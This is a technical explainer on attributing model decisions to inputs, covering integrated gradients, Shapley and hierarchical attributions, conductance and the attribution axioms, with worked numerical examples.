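# Attributing a model's decision to its inputs at several levels: integrated gradients, hierarchical methods and their limits

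## What an attribution is and the levels at which it can be given

Feature attribution is a family of methods for explaining a single decision of a machine-learning model. Suppose a model classes a film review as negative. An attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of the review, that measure how much each part contributed to that result. Software usually draws the scores as a heatmap, with stronger colour over the words that scored higher. Developers use attributions to debug models, and products can show them to people who must act on a prediction, such as a doctor reading a retinal scan. Several attribution methods apply to words and pixels a rule that Lloyd Shapley worked out in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) count dozens of methods from the last decade and note that two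 methods applied to the same prediction often disagree.

### Output, feature and baseline

An attribution method divides a single number among the inputs, and a classifier produces at least two numbers that could be used. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. For a two-way decision with one logit $z$, the probability is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so logits of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become probabilities of 0.50, 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. A word that lifts the logit from 0 to 1 and a word that lifts it from 2 to 3 contribute equally to the logit, but the first adds 0.23 to the probability and the second adds only 0.07.

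An attribution question must therefore specify which output quantity is being explained. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), a software library for explaining language models, uses the logit by default because softmax makes each class's probability depend on the logits of all the classes. The probability of "joy" can rise merely because the logit for "anger" fell. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that scores for a text generator have no fixed meaning until the analyst states which quantity they explain and which parts of the input could receive credit.

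A feature is the smallest part of the input that gets its own score. It may be a pixel, a column of a table (such as income or age) or a token (a word or fragment of a word that a language model processes as one unit).

An attribution also needs something to compare with. When we blame a late train for a missed meeting, we compare that day with one on which the train ran on time. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) include this comparison in their definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Given a model $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ and a baseline $x'$, an attribution is a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to $F(x)$, relative to $x'$. The baseline is a reference input that stands for the absence of the features. They suggest an all-black picture for image models, and zeros in place of each token's embedding (the list of numbers by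 which a network represents the token) for text models. Most methods also aim for completeness, meaning that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline.

### Why the gradient is not enough

The obvious starting point is the gradient, which gives one slope per feature. Each slope measures how fast the output rises when that feature increases by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. In a linear model the slopes are the coefficients, and practitioners regularly debug such models by multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value. The same method for a deep network multiplies each feature's value by that feature's slope at the input.

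Sundararajan and colleagues give a network with a single variable on which the recipe breaks:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. At the baseline $x = 0$, the output $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. The output rises to 1 as $x$ rises to 1. For larger $x$, $1 - x$ is negative, so ReLU returns 0 and the output stays at 1. The slope at $x = 2$, the input to explain, is therefore 0. Multiplying the slope by the input gives $x$ an attribution of 0, even though $x$ is the model's only feature and moved the output from 0 to 1.

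This is gradient saturation, which also occurs in real networks. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the probability scale is flattest where the model is most confident. Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in practice, gradients then concentrate on irrelevant features, and they give a photograph of a fireboat as an example. Their method, integrated gradients (IG), adds up the slopes along the whole path from the baseline to the input.

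Deleting features one at a time does not solve the problem either. If a review contains two insults and either is enough to make the verdict negative, deleting only one leaves the verdict unchanged, so both score zero.

### Levels of detail

The definition does not fix the size of a part. In text, a part can be a token, word, phrase, sentence or document. The document is a natural unit when a prompt holds ten search results and someone wants to know which of them the answer came from. In an image, a part can be a pixel, a region or an object.

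Scores for larger parts of an input tend to be easier to read. Interpreto can score tokens, words or sentences, and it scores words by default because word fragments and the special markers that models insert are hard to interpret. For long texts, even words may be too small. Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CafGa*, object that scoring every word is very inefficient and misses meaning that spans several words, and their tool lets users choose the segments themselves. Using larger parts also reduces computation for images, where a picture of 100 by 100 pixels already has 10,000 features. For this reason, Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018), in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*, started from superpixels (small patches of neighbouring pixels) when they explained a large image classifier.

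An analyst can score a sentence in two ways. One is to compute token scores and combine them. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a procedure that takes a table of how strongly each token influenced each later token, divides it into blocks by sentence, and averages the scores in each block. The other way is to treat the sentence as one unit, delete it, and measure how the output changes. The results can differ even after adjusting for sentence length, because words act jointly and a combination of single-word scores may misstate their joint effect.

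*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) gives an example from fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with a piece of evidence. Scores for single tokens might highlight "Rodney", "California" and "USA", but they cannot show that "Rodney" in the claim matches "Rodney" in the evidence, which is the kind of match a fact-checking model has to detect. Scores for every pair of tokens can show this, though a pair such as "USA" and "California" is still rather cryptic. Pairs of longer spans, such as "the most populous county in the USA" and "Los Angeles County", are easier to understand.

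### The three-word example

A small invented model shows exactly how attributions to words differ from attributions to phrases. It takes the phrase "not very good" as input and outputs a logit for positive sentiment. Masking a word replaces it with a neutral placeholder, and a masked word counts as absent. The baseline is the phrase with all three words masked. Each word can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations.

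| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | −1 |
| very | 0 |
| good | +2 |
| not, very | −1 |
| not, good | −2 |
| very, good | +3 |
| not, very, good | −3 |

Singh and colleagues used the same phrase, without such a table, to illustrate how a network composes meaning. "Very" strengthens "good", and "not" then reverses the result. The numbers above follow this pattern. "Very" alone is worth 0 and "good" alone +2, but together they are worth +3. The extra 1 is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not explain. "Not" and "very good" are worth −1 and +3 separately, which adds up to +2, but the output for the whole phrase is −3, so their interaction is −5. A list of three word scores has no separate entry for that −5, so any method that produces such a list has to spread it over the words somehow.

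How the output is divided among the words depends on the method. Scoring each word by its output when it stands alone gives −1 for "not", 0 for "very" and +2 for "good". These scores add up to +1, but the output for the full phrase is −3. Occlusion, which scores each word by how much the output changes when that word is removed from the full phrase, gives −6, −1 and −2, which add up to −9. It also gives "good" a negative score, because the phrase is less negative without it. *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (Jin, Wei and colleagues, 2019) shows the same effect for "interesting" in "not interesting".

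### The Shapley value

Shapley's rule avoids choosing between "alone" and "last to go". Start with every word absent and add the words one at a time. Credit each word with the change in output at the moment it enters. Then do this for every possible order and average. In symbols, with $v(S)$ for the output when only the words in $S$ are present, and $P$ for the words that come before word $i$ in a given order,

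$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \right]$$

*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) works through a three-player game by hand in this way. The three words in "not very good" can likewise be put in six orders.

| Order of adding | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| not, good, very | −1 | −1 | −1 |
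| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| very, good, not | −6 | 0 | +3 |
| good, not, very | −4 | −1 | +2 |
| good, very, not | −6 | +1 | +2 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −3.17 | −0.17 | +0.33 |

In the fourth row, "very" enters first and leaves the output at 0, "good" raises it to +3, and "not" lowers it to −3, a change of −6. The changes in each row add up to −3 because every order begins at 0 and ends at −3. The averages therefore also add up to −3, so completeness holds.

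The attributions sum to the right total, but the +0.33 for "good" is an average of contributions with opposite signs. The word adds +3, +2 and +2 when it enters before "not", and −2, −1 and −2 when it enters after. These nearly cancel, so a reader of the heatmap would think the word hardly matters. The word scores also understate the phrase "very good": they sum to about +0.17, while the phrase by itself is worth +3. Jin and colleagues make the general point that the importance of a phrase is often a non-linear combination of the importance of its words.

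One remedy is to treat a phrase as a group and give it a single score. Another is to keep several levels in a hierarchy, a tree with single features at the bottom, the whole input at the top and a score at each node. With the outputs from the table as scores, the tree for the example has −1, 0 and +2 at the bottom, +3 where "very" and "good" join, and −3 at the top, so it shows the step where the reversal happens. Choosing the groups is difficult because a 20-word sentence has 210 unbroken phrases, counting single words, and 210 scores are too many to read through.

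Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which takes 8 runs for three words and over a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible beyond 20 features, and practitioners instead estimate the average from a random sample of orders. The Owen value, a version for groups, uses only the orders that keep the members of each group together.

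### Faithfulness and plausibility

The occlusion score of −2 for "good" accurately describes the invented model, because masking the word changes the output from −3 to −1, even though the score looks like a mistake. An explanation's agreement with what the model computes is separate from its agreement with what a person expects. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses the usual names for these properties, faithfulness and plausibility.

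They consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge is arguably worse off than with no explanation, because the judge has no reason to doubt it. People also can't check whether an explanation is faithful just by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

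Better decisions by users do not show that an attribution is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps, and their decisions would improve, although every highlight is random. Sun therefore treats utility, or help with a concrete task, as a third property with its own tests.

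These properties can diverge in measurements as well as in thought experiments. Sun compared highlights of single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. The span pairs did best on most properties but showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotations and comprehensiveness, a faithfulness measure of how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed. This trade-off is understandable because annotators mark the words that would justify the answer to a person, and the model may have reached the answer from other words.

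### What people ask of an attribution

The most common question is which parts of the input mattered, and how much. In an example from Nguyen, a developer who finds an invented fact in a machine-written summary wants to know whether it came from the source document or from the text the model had already generated. Attribution scores are at least the right kind of answer to this question, provided the developer has settled what they measure.

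People also want to know what would change the output, and the scores can mislead them about this. For example, "good" has a Shapley value of +0.33, yet deleting it makes the output less negative.

An auditor may also ask whether the model relies on something it should not. Sundararajan and colleagues trained a network to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, and IG showed that it treated the word "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, which few people would defend. The hockey photograph in Singh and colleagues' paper is harder to judge. Their method showed that an image classifier reached the label "puck" partly from the player's skates, and that the score for "puck" rose clearly above those of the other leading labels only when the patch with the skates and the patch with the puck merged. Skates tend to appear near pucks, so using them is reasonable on the photographs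 the classifier was trained on, but it may be a fault anywhere else. The attribution shows that the classifier used the skates, but a person still has to decide whether it should have.

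## Computing integrated gradients

IG averages a feature's slope over the straight line from the baseline to the input. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The variable $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way along the line, 0 at the baseline $x'$ and 1 at the input $x$. The integral is the average slope for feature $i$ over the line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature moved. A computer can only take slopes at a finite number of points, so Sundararajan and colleagues replace the integral with a sum over $m$ equal steps:

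$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\left(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}$$

### The procedure

1. Choose the output to explain, usually the logit of the class that the model picked for this input. Keep that class fixed even if the model prefers another one somewhere along the line. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, explain how unsure a medical question-answering model is about its chosen answer, and they hold the answer fixed because the scores would otherwise mix two different quantities.
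2. Fix a baseline. Skipping this step still selects one: the Captum's *Integrated Gradients* guide, for a widely used PyTorch library, notes that the software fills in zeros if the user supplies nothing.
3. Interpolate, which means forming $m$ points between the baseline and the input. With a black baseline, these are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness. For text they are mixtures of embeddings, and most of them correspond to no actual word.
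4. Take the gradient of the output at each point. One backward pass through the network gives the slopes for all features together, so a picture with 10,000 pixels needs no more passes than a table with ten columns.
5. Average each feature's slopes over the $m$ points.
6. Multiply each average by the difference between that feature's value at the input and at the baseline.
7. Add up all the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If the two disagree by more than a few per cent, increase $m$ and repeat.

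Integrated gradients can be computed by hand for $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. From the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 2)$, the output rises from 0 to 2. Points on the line between them have the form $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which is $2\alpha$ on the line and averages 1. Since $x_1$ increases by 1, its score is 1. The slope for $x_2$ equals $x_1$, which averages 0.5, and $x_2$ increases by 2, so its score is also 1. The scores add up to 2, the total change in output.

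| Where the slopes come from | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The input only | 2 | 2 | 4 | 100% |
| 10 right endpoints ($\alpha$ = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 10% |
| 100 right endpoints | 1.01 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1% |
| 10 midpoints ($\alpha$ = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Right endpoints are slightly too close to the input, where this function's slopes are steepest, so the scores are too high by $1/m$. Midpoints remove this error because the slope changes at a constant rate along the line, so the excess in one half of each step cancels the shortfall in the other half.

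For the previous section's function, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, the slope at $x = 2$ gave $x$ a score of 0. On the line from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so IG gives $x$ a score of 1, exactly the rise in the output. Ten midpoints also give exactly 1 because the bend happens to fall halfway. ReLU networks have many such bends, and the result can be inexact when they fall elsewhere. At $x = 3$, the bend comes a third of the way along, so only three of the ten midpoints land on the sloping part and the score is 0.9 instead of 1.

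### How many steps

In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the right total. They used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation network, which they described as highly nonlinear.

Library defaults now sit near the low end of that range. Captum uses 50 steps, placed by the Gauss-Legendre rule, which uses unevenly spaced points with unequal weights and is very accurate for smooth functions. Seldon's *Integrated Gradients* page lists the same two defaults for the Alibi library, and the example on Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* page also uses 50 steps. Inseq, a library for explaining text generators, uses 300 in its example of an English-to-French translation model. Research code varies more. *LIG* (2026), which applies IG inside the layers of the language model BERT, typically uses 32 steps. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a visual tool for graph-based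 models of the Earth system, balances the number of steps against waiting time. With 4 steps, the gap between the scores' total and the true output difference varied considerably from case to case.

None of these defaults is evidence that 50 steps are enough for a particular model. Achara and colleagues attributed a measure of uncertainty for a language model with 3 billion parameters. They first used expected gradients, a relative of IG that draws both the baseline and the point on the line at random. In four test cases, drawing more samples hardly changed the ranking of the tokens (the median rank correlation was 0.995 with ordinary prompts as baselines). Yet the scores missed the output difference by a median of 0.065, and by 0.64 when the baseline was all zeros, which is a large error for an output between 0 and 1.

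They then switched to IG itself, with 32-bit arithmetic and a denser set of points. For one question that they compared with 128 baselines, they used 512 points for 123 of the baselines and 2,048 for the other five, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations for a single explanation. The average miss was 0.004. The number format also matters. One of their runs on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 produced infinite or undefined scores in one 16-bit format and ordinary scores in another. The four test cases were artificial, so the counts do not transfer to other models, but they do mean that someone explaining a language model should expect to need far more than 50 steps and should check whether the number used is enough. A user who only wants the order of the top few tokens may need fewer.

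### What the sum check can miss

Checking the gap between the total and the output difference takes little compute and measures numerical error. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for the plain sum over steps, this gap equals the absolute error of the numerical integral. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) measured the gap for a variant of IG that follows causal relations between features and found that it roughly halved whenever the number of steps doubled, the same $1/m$ pattern as in the product example.

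But the gap measures the error in the total, and errors in individual scores can cancel. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$. The exact scores are +1 and −1. Ten right endpoints give +1.1 and −1.1, which are both 10% off, but the check passes because their sum and the output difference are both 0. *GNN-VIEW* correlates the scores from $m$ steps with those from $2m$ steps, which gives some protection against this. Correlation alone would miss a case like this one, where both scores shrink in proportion, so it is better to compare the values as well. With several baselines, Achara and colleagues check each one separately before averaging, because errors can also cancel across baselines.

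The check also does not detect mistakes made before the integration starts. In one of Achara and colleagues' cases, adding a decisive test result to a medical question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. They wanted to use the question without the result as the baseline, but IG needs both texts to have the same number of tokens, so they fitted the shorter question to the longer one's token positions. Measured from this altered baseline, the uncertainty rose by 0.003. The IG scores added up to that 0.003 almost exactly, so they explained the small rise instead of the large fall that the researchers were studying. Running the baseline through the model twice, once normally and once as prepared for IG, reveals the problem before any scores are computed.

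### From embedding dimensions to tokens, and from pixels to regions

For a text model, IG scores each of the hundreds or thousands of dimensions in a token's embedding separately, so the user has to pool these scores to get one per token. Suppose embeddings have only three dimensions, and token A's scores are +0.5, −0.4 and +0.1, while token B's are +0.3, 0 and 0.

| Token | Signed sum | Sum of absolute values | Euclidean length |
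|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The signed sum ranks B first, and the other two rank A first. Only the signed sums keep completeness, because they add up to 0.5, the change in the output, while the absolute values add up to 1.3. But in the signed sum, A's large positive and negative values cancel. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares) and use the signed sum to check the total. Lengths have no sign, so a token with 20% of the total length did not necessarily cause 20% of the change, and may even have pushed the output in the opposite direction.

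Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, faced the same choice when they trained image classifiers to give stable attributions. They added a penalty for the size of the IG scores between an image and a slightly altered copy. Measuring size with absolute values prevents large changes in individual attributions from cancelling out and leaving the penalty small, as they can with a signed sum.

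In an image, a pixel's score is the sum of its scores for the red, green and blue channels, and a region's score is the sum of its pixels' scores. If the regions cover the image without overlapping, their scores add up to the output difference. Large regions tend to have large totals because they contain more pixels. Averaging over the pixels instead corrects for size but loses completeness. As with sentences, a region's summed score may differ from the score it would get if treated as one unit.

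When a model generates text, every input token has a score for every output token, which adds another round of pooling. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) offers IG through Inseq for OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, and computes each input token's peak and mean contribution. The peak favours tokens with a high score for one output token, while the mean favours tokens with moderate scores for many. The 18 students who tried the tool gave the full heatmap a median ease-of-use rating of 3 out of 5, the lowest in the study.

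### Splitting the same total among hidden units

The gradients in IG already pass through every layer of the network, so the chain rule can sort the same integral by hidden unit instead of by input. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, call a hidden unit's share its conductance. For a unit with activation $h$ it is

$$\mathrm{Cond}_h(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial h} \cdot \frac{dh}{d\alpha} \, d\alpha$$

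To compute a unit's conductance, we multiply the change in its activation at each small step along the line by the slope of the output with respect to that unit, then add up the results. If every connection from input to output passes through a layer, the conductances in that layer add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. The next layer has the same total, and so do the input scores.

*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the bookkeeping with a toy model that computes $a + b - ab$. Suppose one hidden unit $c$ computes the product $ab$, while $a$ and $b$ also feed the output directly. Changing the inputs from a baseline of zeros to $a = -1$ and $b = 2$ moves the output from 0 to 3 along four routes.

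| Route | Contribution |
|---|---|
| $a$ → output | −1 |
| $a$ → $c$ → output | +1 |
| $b$ → $c$ → output | +1 |
| $b$ → output | +2 |

Adding the routes that start at each input gives the IG scores, 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$. Adding the routes through $c$ gives its conductance, 2, and including the direct links of −1 and +2 again gives a total of 3. The score for $a$ is 0 because two opposite effects cancel, but resetting $a$ to 0 would lower the output from 3 to 2.

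Liu and colleagues found the same thing in a network trained on handwritten digits. One hidden unit was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the logit for "3". When they split its effect among the 16,384 routes from that unit to the output, they found strong positive and negative contributions that cancelled. Someone who looked only at the unit's score might have concluded that its effects were weak. The number of routes grows rapidly with depth, reaching about $10^{28}$ in the largest network they tried, so they used a search that finds the strongest routes without listing them all.

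Dhamdhere and colleagues wrote conductance as a sum of integrals, one for each input. Computing it in TensorFlow required extra operators and did not scale well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the sum over inputs can be eliminated, which leaves the formula above. As the input moves in a straight line, the hidden layer's activations trace a curve, and conductance is a path integral along that curve. It therefore takes about as much computation as ordinary IG. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that the same calculation extends to groups of units in a layer and to chains of units across layers.

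Conductance does help find units that matter. Dhamdhere and colleagues summed it over each filter (a set of units that look for the same pattern in different places) in an image classifier with 5,484 filters. Starting from the filters with the highest conductance, they had to switch off only 3.7 on average, and never more than 16, before the predicted label changed. When they switched off single filters, however, the product of activation and gradient tracked the resulting drop in the score better than conductance did, with a correlation of 0.92 against 0.79. They attribute this to the test, since removing one filter at a time closely resembles taking a gradient. Conductance did better in a separate test that lacks this resemblance, in which they trained small classifiers on a few selected filters. With five filters, accuracy over four tasks was 69% for conductance and 57% for the product.

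Shrikumar and colleagues tested whether the conductances of a set of units predict the effect of returning the whole set to its baseline values. In the second layer of a digit classifier, the average error was 255.5 with 10 integration steps and 255.7 with 100, so the error did not come from approximating the integral. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up correctly over the full layer, but not over a subset of its units. DeepLIFT, a faster method that compares activations with their baseline values and needs no integral, had an error of 145.7 on the same test.

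Path integration can score a network's weights as well as its units. *IGU-LoRA* (2026) integrates the gradient of the training loss with respect to each weight, sampling the steps at random to save time. The results determine which parts of a model get more trainable parameters during fine-tuning.

### Two of the original applications

Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors grade from photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues applied IG to a network that predicts the grade, with a black image as the baseline. In the photograph they show, the scores concentrate on a few small areas that match visible lesions. The rims of the lesions have positive scores and the interiors have negative ones. They conclude that the network focuses on the boundary, but a network that detects dark spots could produce the same scores. Every pixel starts at black and gets brighter along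 the line, so a negative score means that brightening the interior lowered the predicted grade on average. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing the network on edited photographs. Pooling the scores into a signed sum over a whole lesion would subtract the interior from the rim, and could make the lesion look unimportant.

The chemistry application gave a firmer result. The networks predict whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, using features of its atoms and of each pair of atoms. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues added up the scores by type of feature. Bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%, which leaves 57% for the atoms.

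In a second network of the same family, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This makes little chemical sense, because an atom's surroundings affect how it behaves. It was unclear from the scores alone whether the network or the attribution method was at fault, so the researchers inspected the architecture. They found that it did not fully combine the atom features with the pair features, so any two atoms of the same element with the same number of bonds of each type contributed identically to the prediction, whatever they were bonded to.

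## The axioms and how far they determine a method

When several atoms in the chemistry example had identical scores, the fault could have been in the network or in the attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could find no experiment that could tell the two apart. One common test changes the highest-scoring pixels at random and measures how far the model's confidence falls. But confidence may fall only because the altered photograph looks like nothing the network saw in training. Another test measures how much of the total score lies inside a hand-drawn box around the object. In their photograph of a cabbage butterfly, IG also gave credit to the leaf. The leaf may have helped the network, so a low share inside the box does not prove that the method went wrong.

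An axiom is a property that a method must have on every model and every input. Sarpong and Commey point out that "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem, so it holds for every dataset. If a method provably satisfies an axiom, a strange score can't come from violating it, and the analyst can look for the cause elsewhere. Six axioms for single features recur in the literature. Below, $A_i(x, x', F)$ is the score a method gives to feature $i$ of input $x$, for model $F$ and baseline $x'$.

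### Sensitivity and implementation invariance

Sensitivity requires that if the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, then $A_i(x, x', F) \neq 0$. Plain gradients break this axiom because of saturation, as they did on $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$.

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods for images, break it in another way. Both send a signal backwards from the output to the inputs, and both block the signal at a ReLU if it is negative. Sundararajan and colleagues test them on this small network:

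$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

With $x_1$ fixed at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. The signal reaching $x_2$'s ReLU is negative, so both methods block it and give $x_2$ a score of 0.

Implementation invariance concerns pairs of networks. If $F(x) = G(x)$ for every input $x$, then $A(x, x', F)$ must equal $A(x, x', G)$, however differently the two networks are built. A second network from the same paper makes a good test:

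$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks differ only in where they subtract the 1. When $x_1$ is at least 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ are equal. When $x_1$ is below 1, the outer ReLU receives zero or less in both networks, so both output 0. The two networks therefore give the same output for every input. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(3, 1)$. The scores are as follows:

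| Method | Scores in $f$ | Scores in $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |

DeepLIFT divides the change in each unit's activation among its inputs. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, with +3 coming from $x_1$ and −1 from $x_2$. The ReLU's output rises by only 1, so DeepLIFT halves both contributions. In $g$, the inner ReLU has already reduced the contribution of $x_1$ to 2, and the outer ReLU passes on the full change, so the contributions stay the same. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself, working backwards through the network in proportion to what each unit contributed. It gives the same scores as DeepLIFT here if constants such as the −1 receive no share.

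IG gives both networks the same scores because it uses only the function's slopes, which do not depend on how a programmer broke the function into steps. Sundararajan and colleagues trace the problem with DeepLIFT and LRP to the chain rule, which holds for gradients but generally fails for the finite differences these methods use. They note that this could matter in practice because a network with more parameters than it needs can reach the same function through different weights, depending on how training started. These methods would explain two such copies differently.

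The axiom suits an analyst who wants to know how the output depends on the inputs, but a researcher studying a network's internal steps may have good reason to want different scores for $f$ and $g$.

### Dummy, linearity, completeness and symmetry

The dummy axiom requires that $A_i(x, x', F) = 0$ if the model $F$ does not depend on the feature $x_i$. Dividing the change in output equally among all the features would violate this axiom, since features that the model ignores would also get a share.

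Linearity is about models that are weighted sums of other models:

$$A(x, x', aF + bG) = a\,A(x, x', F) + b\,A(x, x', G)$$

If a model averages the outputs of two networks, a word's score for the combined output is the average of its scores for the two networks. Many heatmaps lose this property because they display absolute values. Suppose one network computes $x_1$ and another computes $-x_1$. Their average is always 0, so $x_1$ should score 0, but at $x_1 = 1$ both absolute scores are 1, and so is their average.

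Completeness, $\sum_i A_i(x, x', F) = F(x) - F(x')$, is the axiom that occlusion broke in the three-word example.

The last axiom, symmetry, applies when swapping the values of $x_i$ and $x_j$ never changes the output of $F$. If the two features also have equal values in the input ($x_i = x_j$) and in the baseline ($x'_i = x'_j$), they must get equal scores. A method that adds features in one fixed order violates symmetry. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, adding $x_1$ first leaves the output at 0, and then adding $x_2$ raises it to 1, so $x_1$ scores 0 and $x_2$ scores 1.

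### Why IG satisfies all six

The proof of completeness follows the output along the straight line. The fundamental theorem of calculus equates the total change in the output with the integral of its rate of change, and the chain rule splits that rate into one term for each feature:

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{d\alpha} F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

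The terms on the right are the IG scores, so the scores add up to the change in output.

Networks with ReLUs have bends where the slope does not exist, so the proof needs a condition on $F$. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that $F$ is continuous and that its slopes exist almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) showed that this condition is too weak. Its counterexample is Cantor's staircase, a continuous function that rises from 0 to 1 although its slope is 0 almost everywhere. Integrating its slope gives 0 instead of 1.

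They replaced the condition with two others. $F$ must have a limit on its steepness, which rules out the staircase, and its slopes must exist at almost every point of the path itself. Common networks meet the first condition, but the second can fail for a particular input. For example, $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has a bend wherever $x_1 = x_2$, and the straight line from the baseline $(0, 0)$ to the input $(1, 1)$ lies entirely on that bend, so IG is undefined for that input. Software would still return scores, but they would depend on the library's convention for ties.

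Sensitivity follows from completeness and the factor $x_i - x'_i$. If only feature $i$ changed and the output changed too, this factor is 0 for every other feature, so those features score 0. By completeness, feature $i$ must then score the whole change in output, which is not 0. Completeness alone is not enough, as *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* points out. For example, a method that always assigns the entire change to the first feature is complete, but it violates sensitivity when the output changed and only the second feature differs.

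The other axioms are easier to prove. A feature that the model ignores has a slope of 0 everywhere, so its attribution is 0, as the dummy axiom requires. Linearity holds because the slope or integral of a weighted sum is the sum of the individual slopes or integrals with the same weights. If two interchangeable features have equal values at the baseline and the input, they are equal at every point on the line between, so their slopes are also equal along the line and symmetry holds.

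### The origin in cost sharing

The formula for IG is older than deep learning. In 1974 Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory of games with a continuum of players, each too small to matter alone. According to *Potential, consistency, and cost allocation prices* (2004), Billera, Heath and Raanan used this theory to set prices when several goods share a production cost. They applied it to internal telephone billing in 1978.

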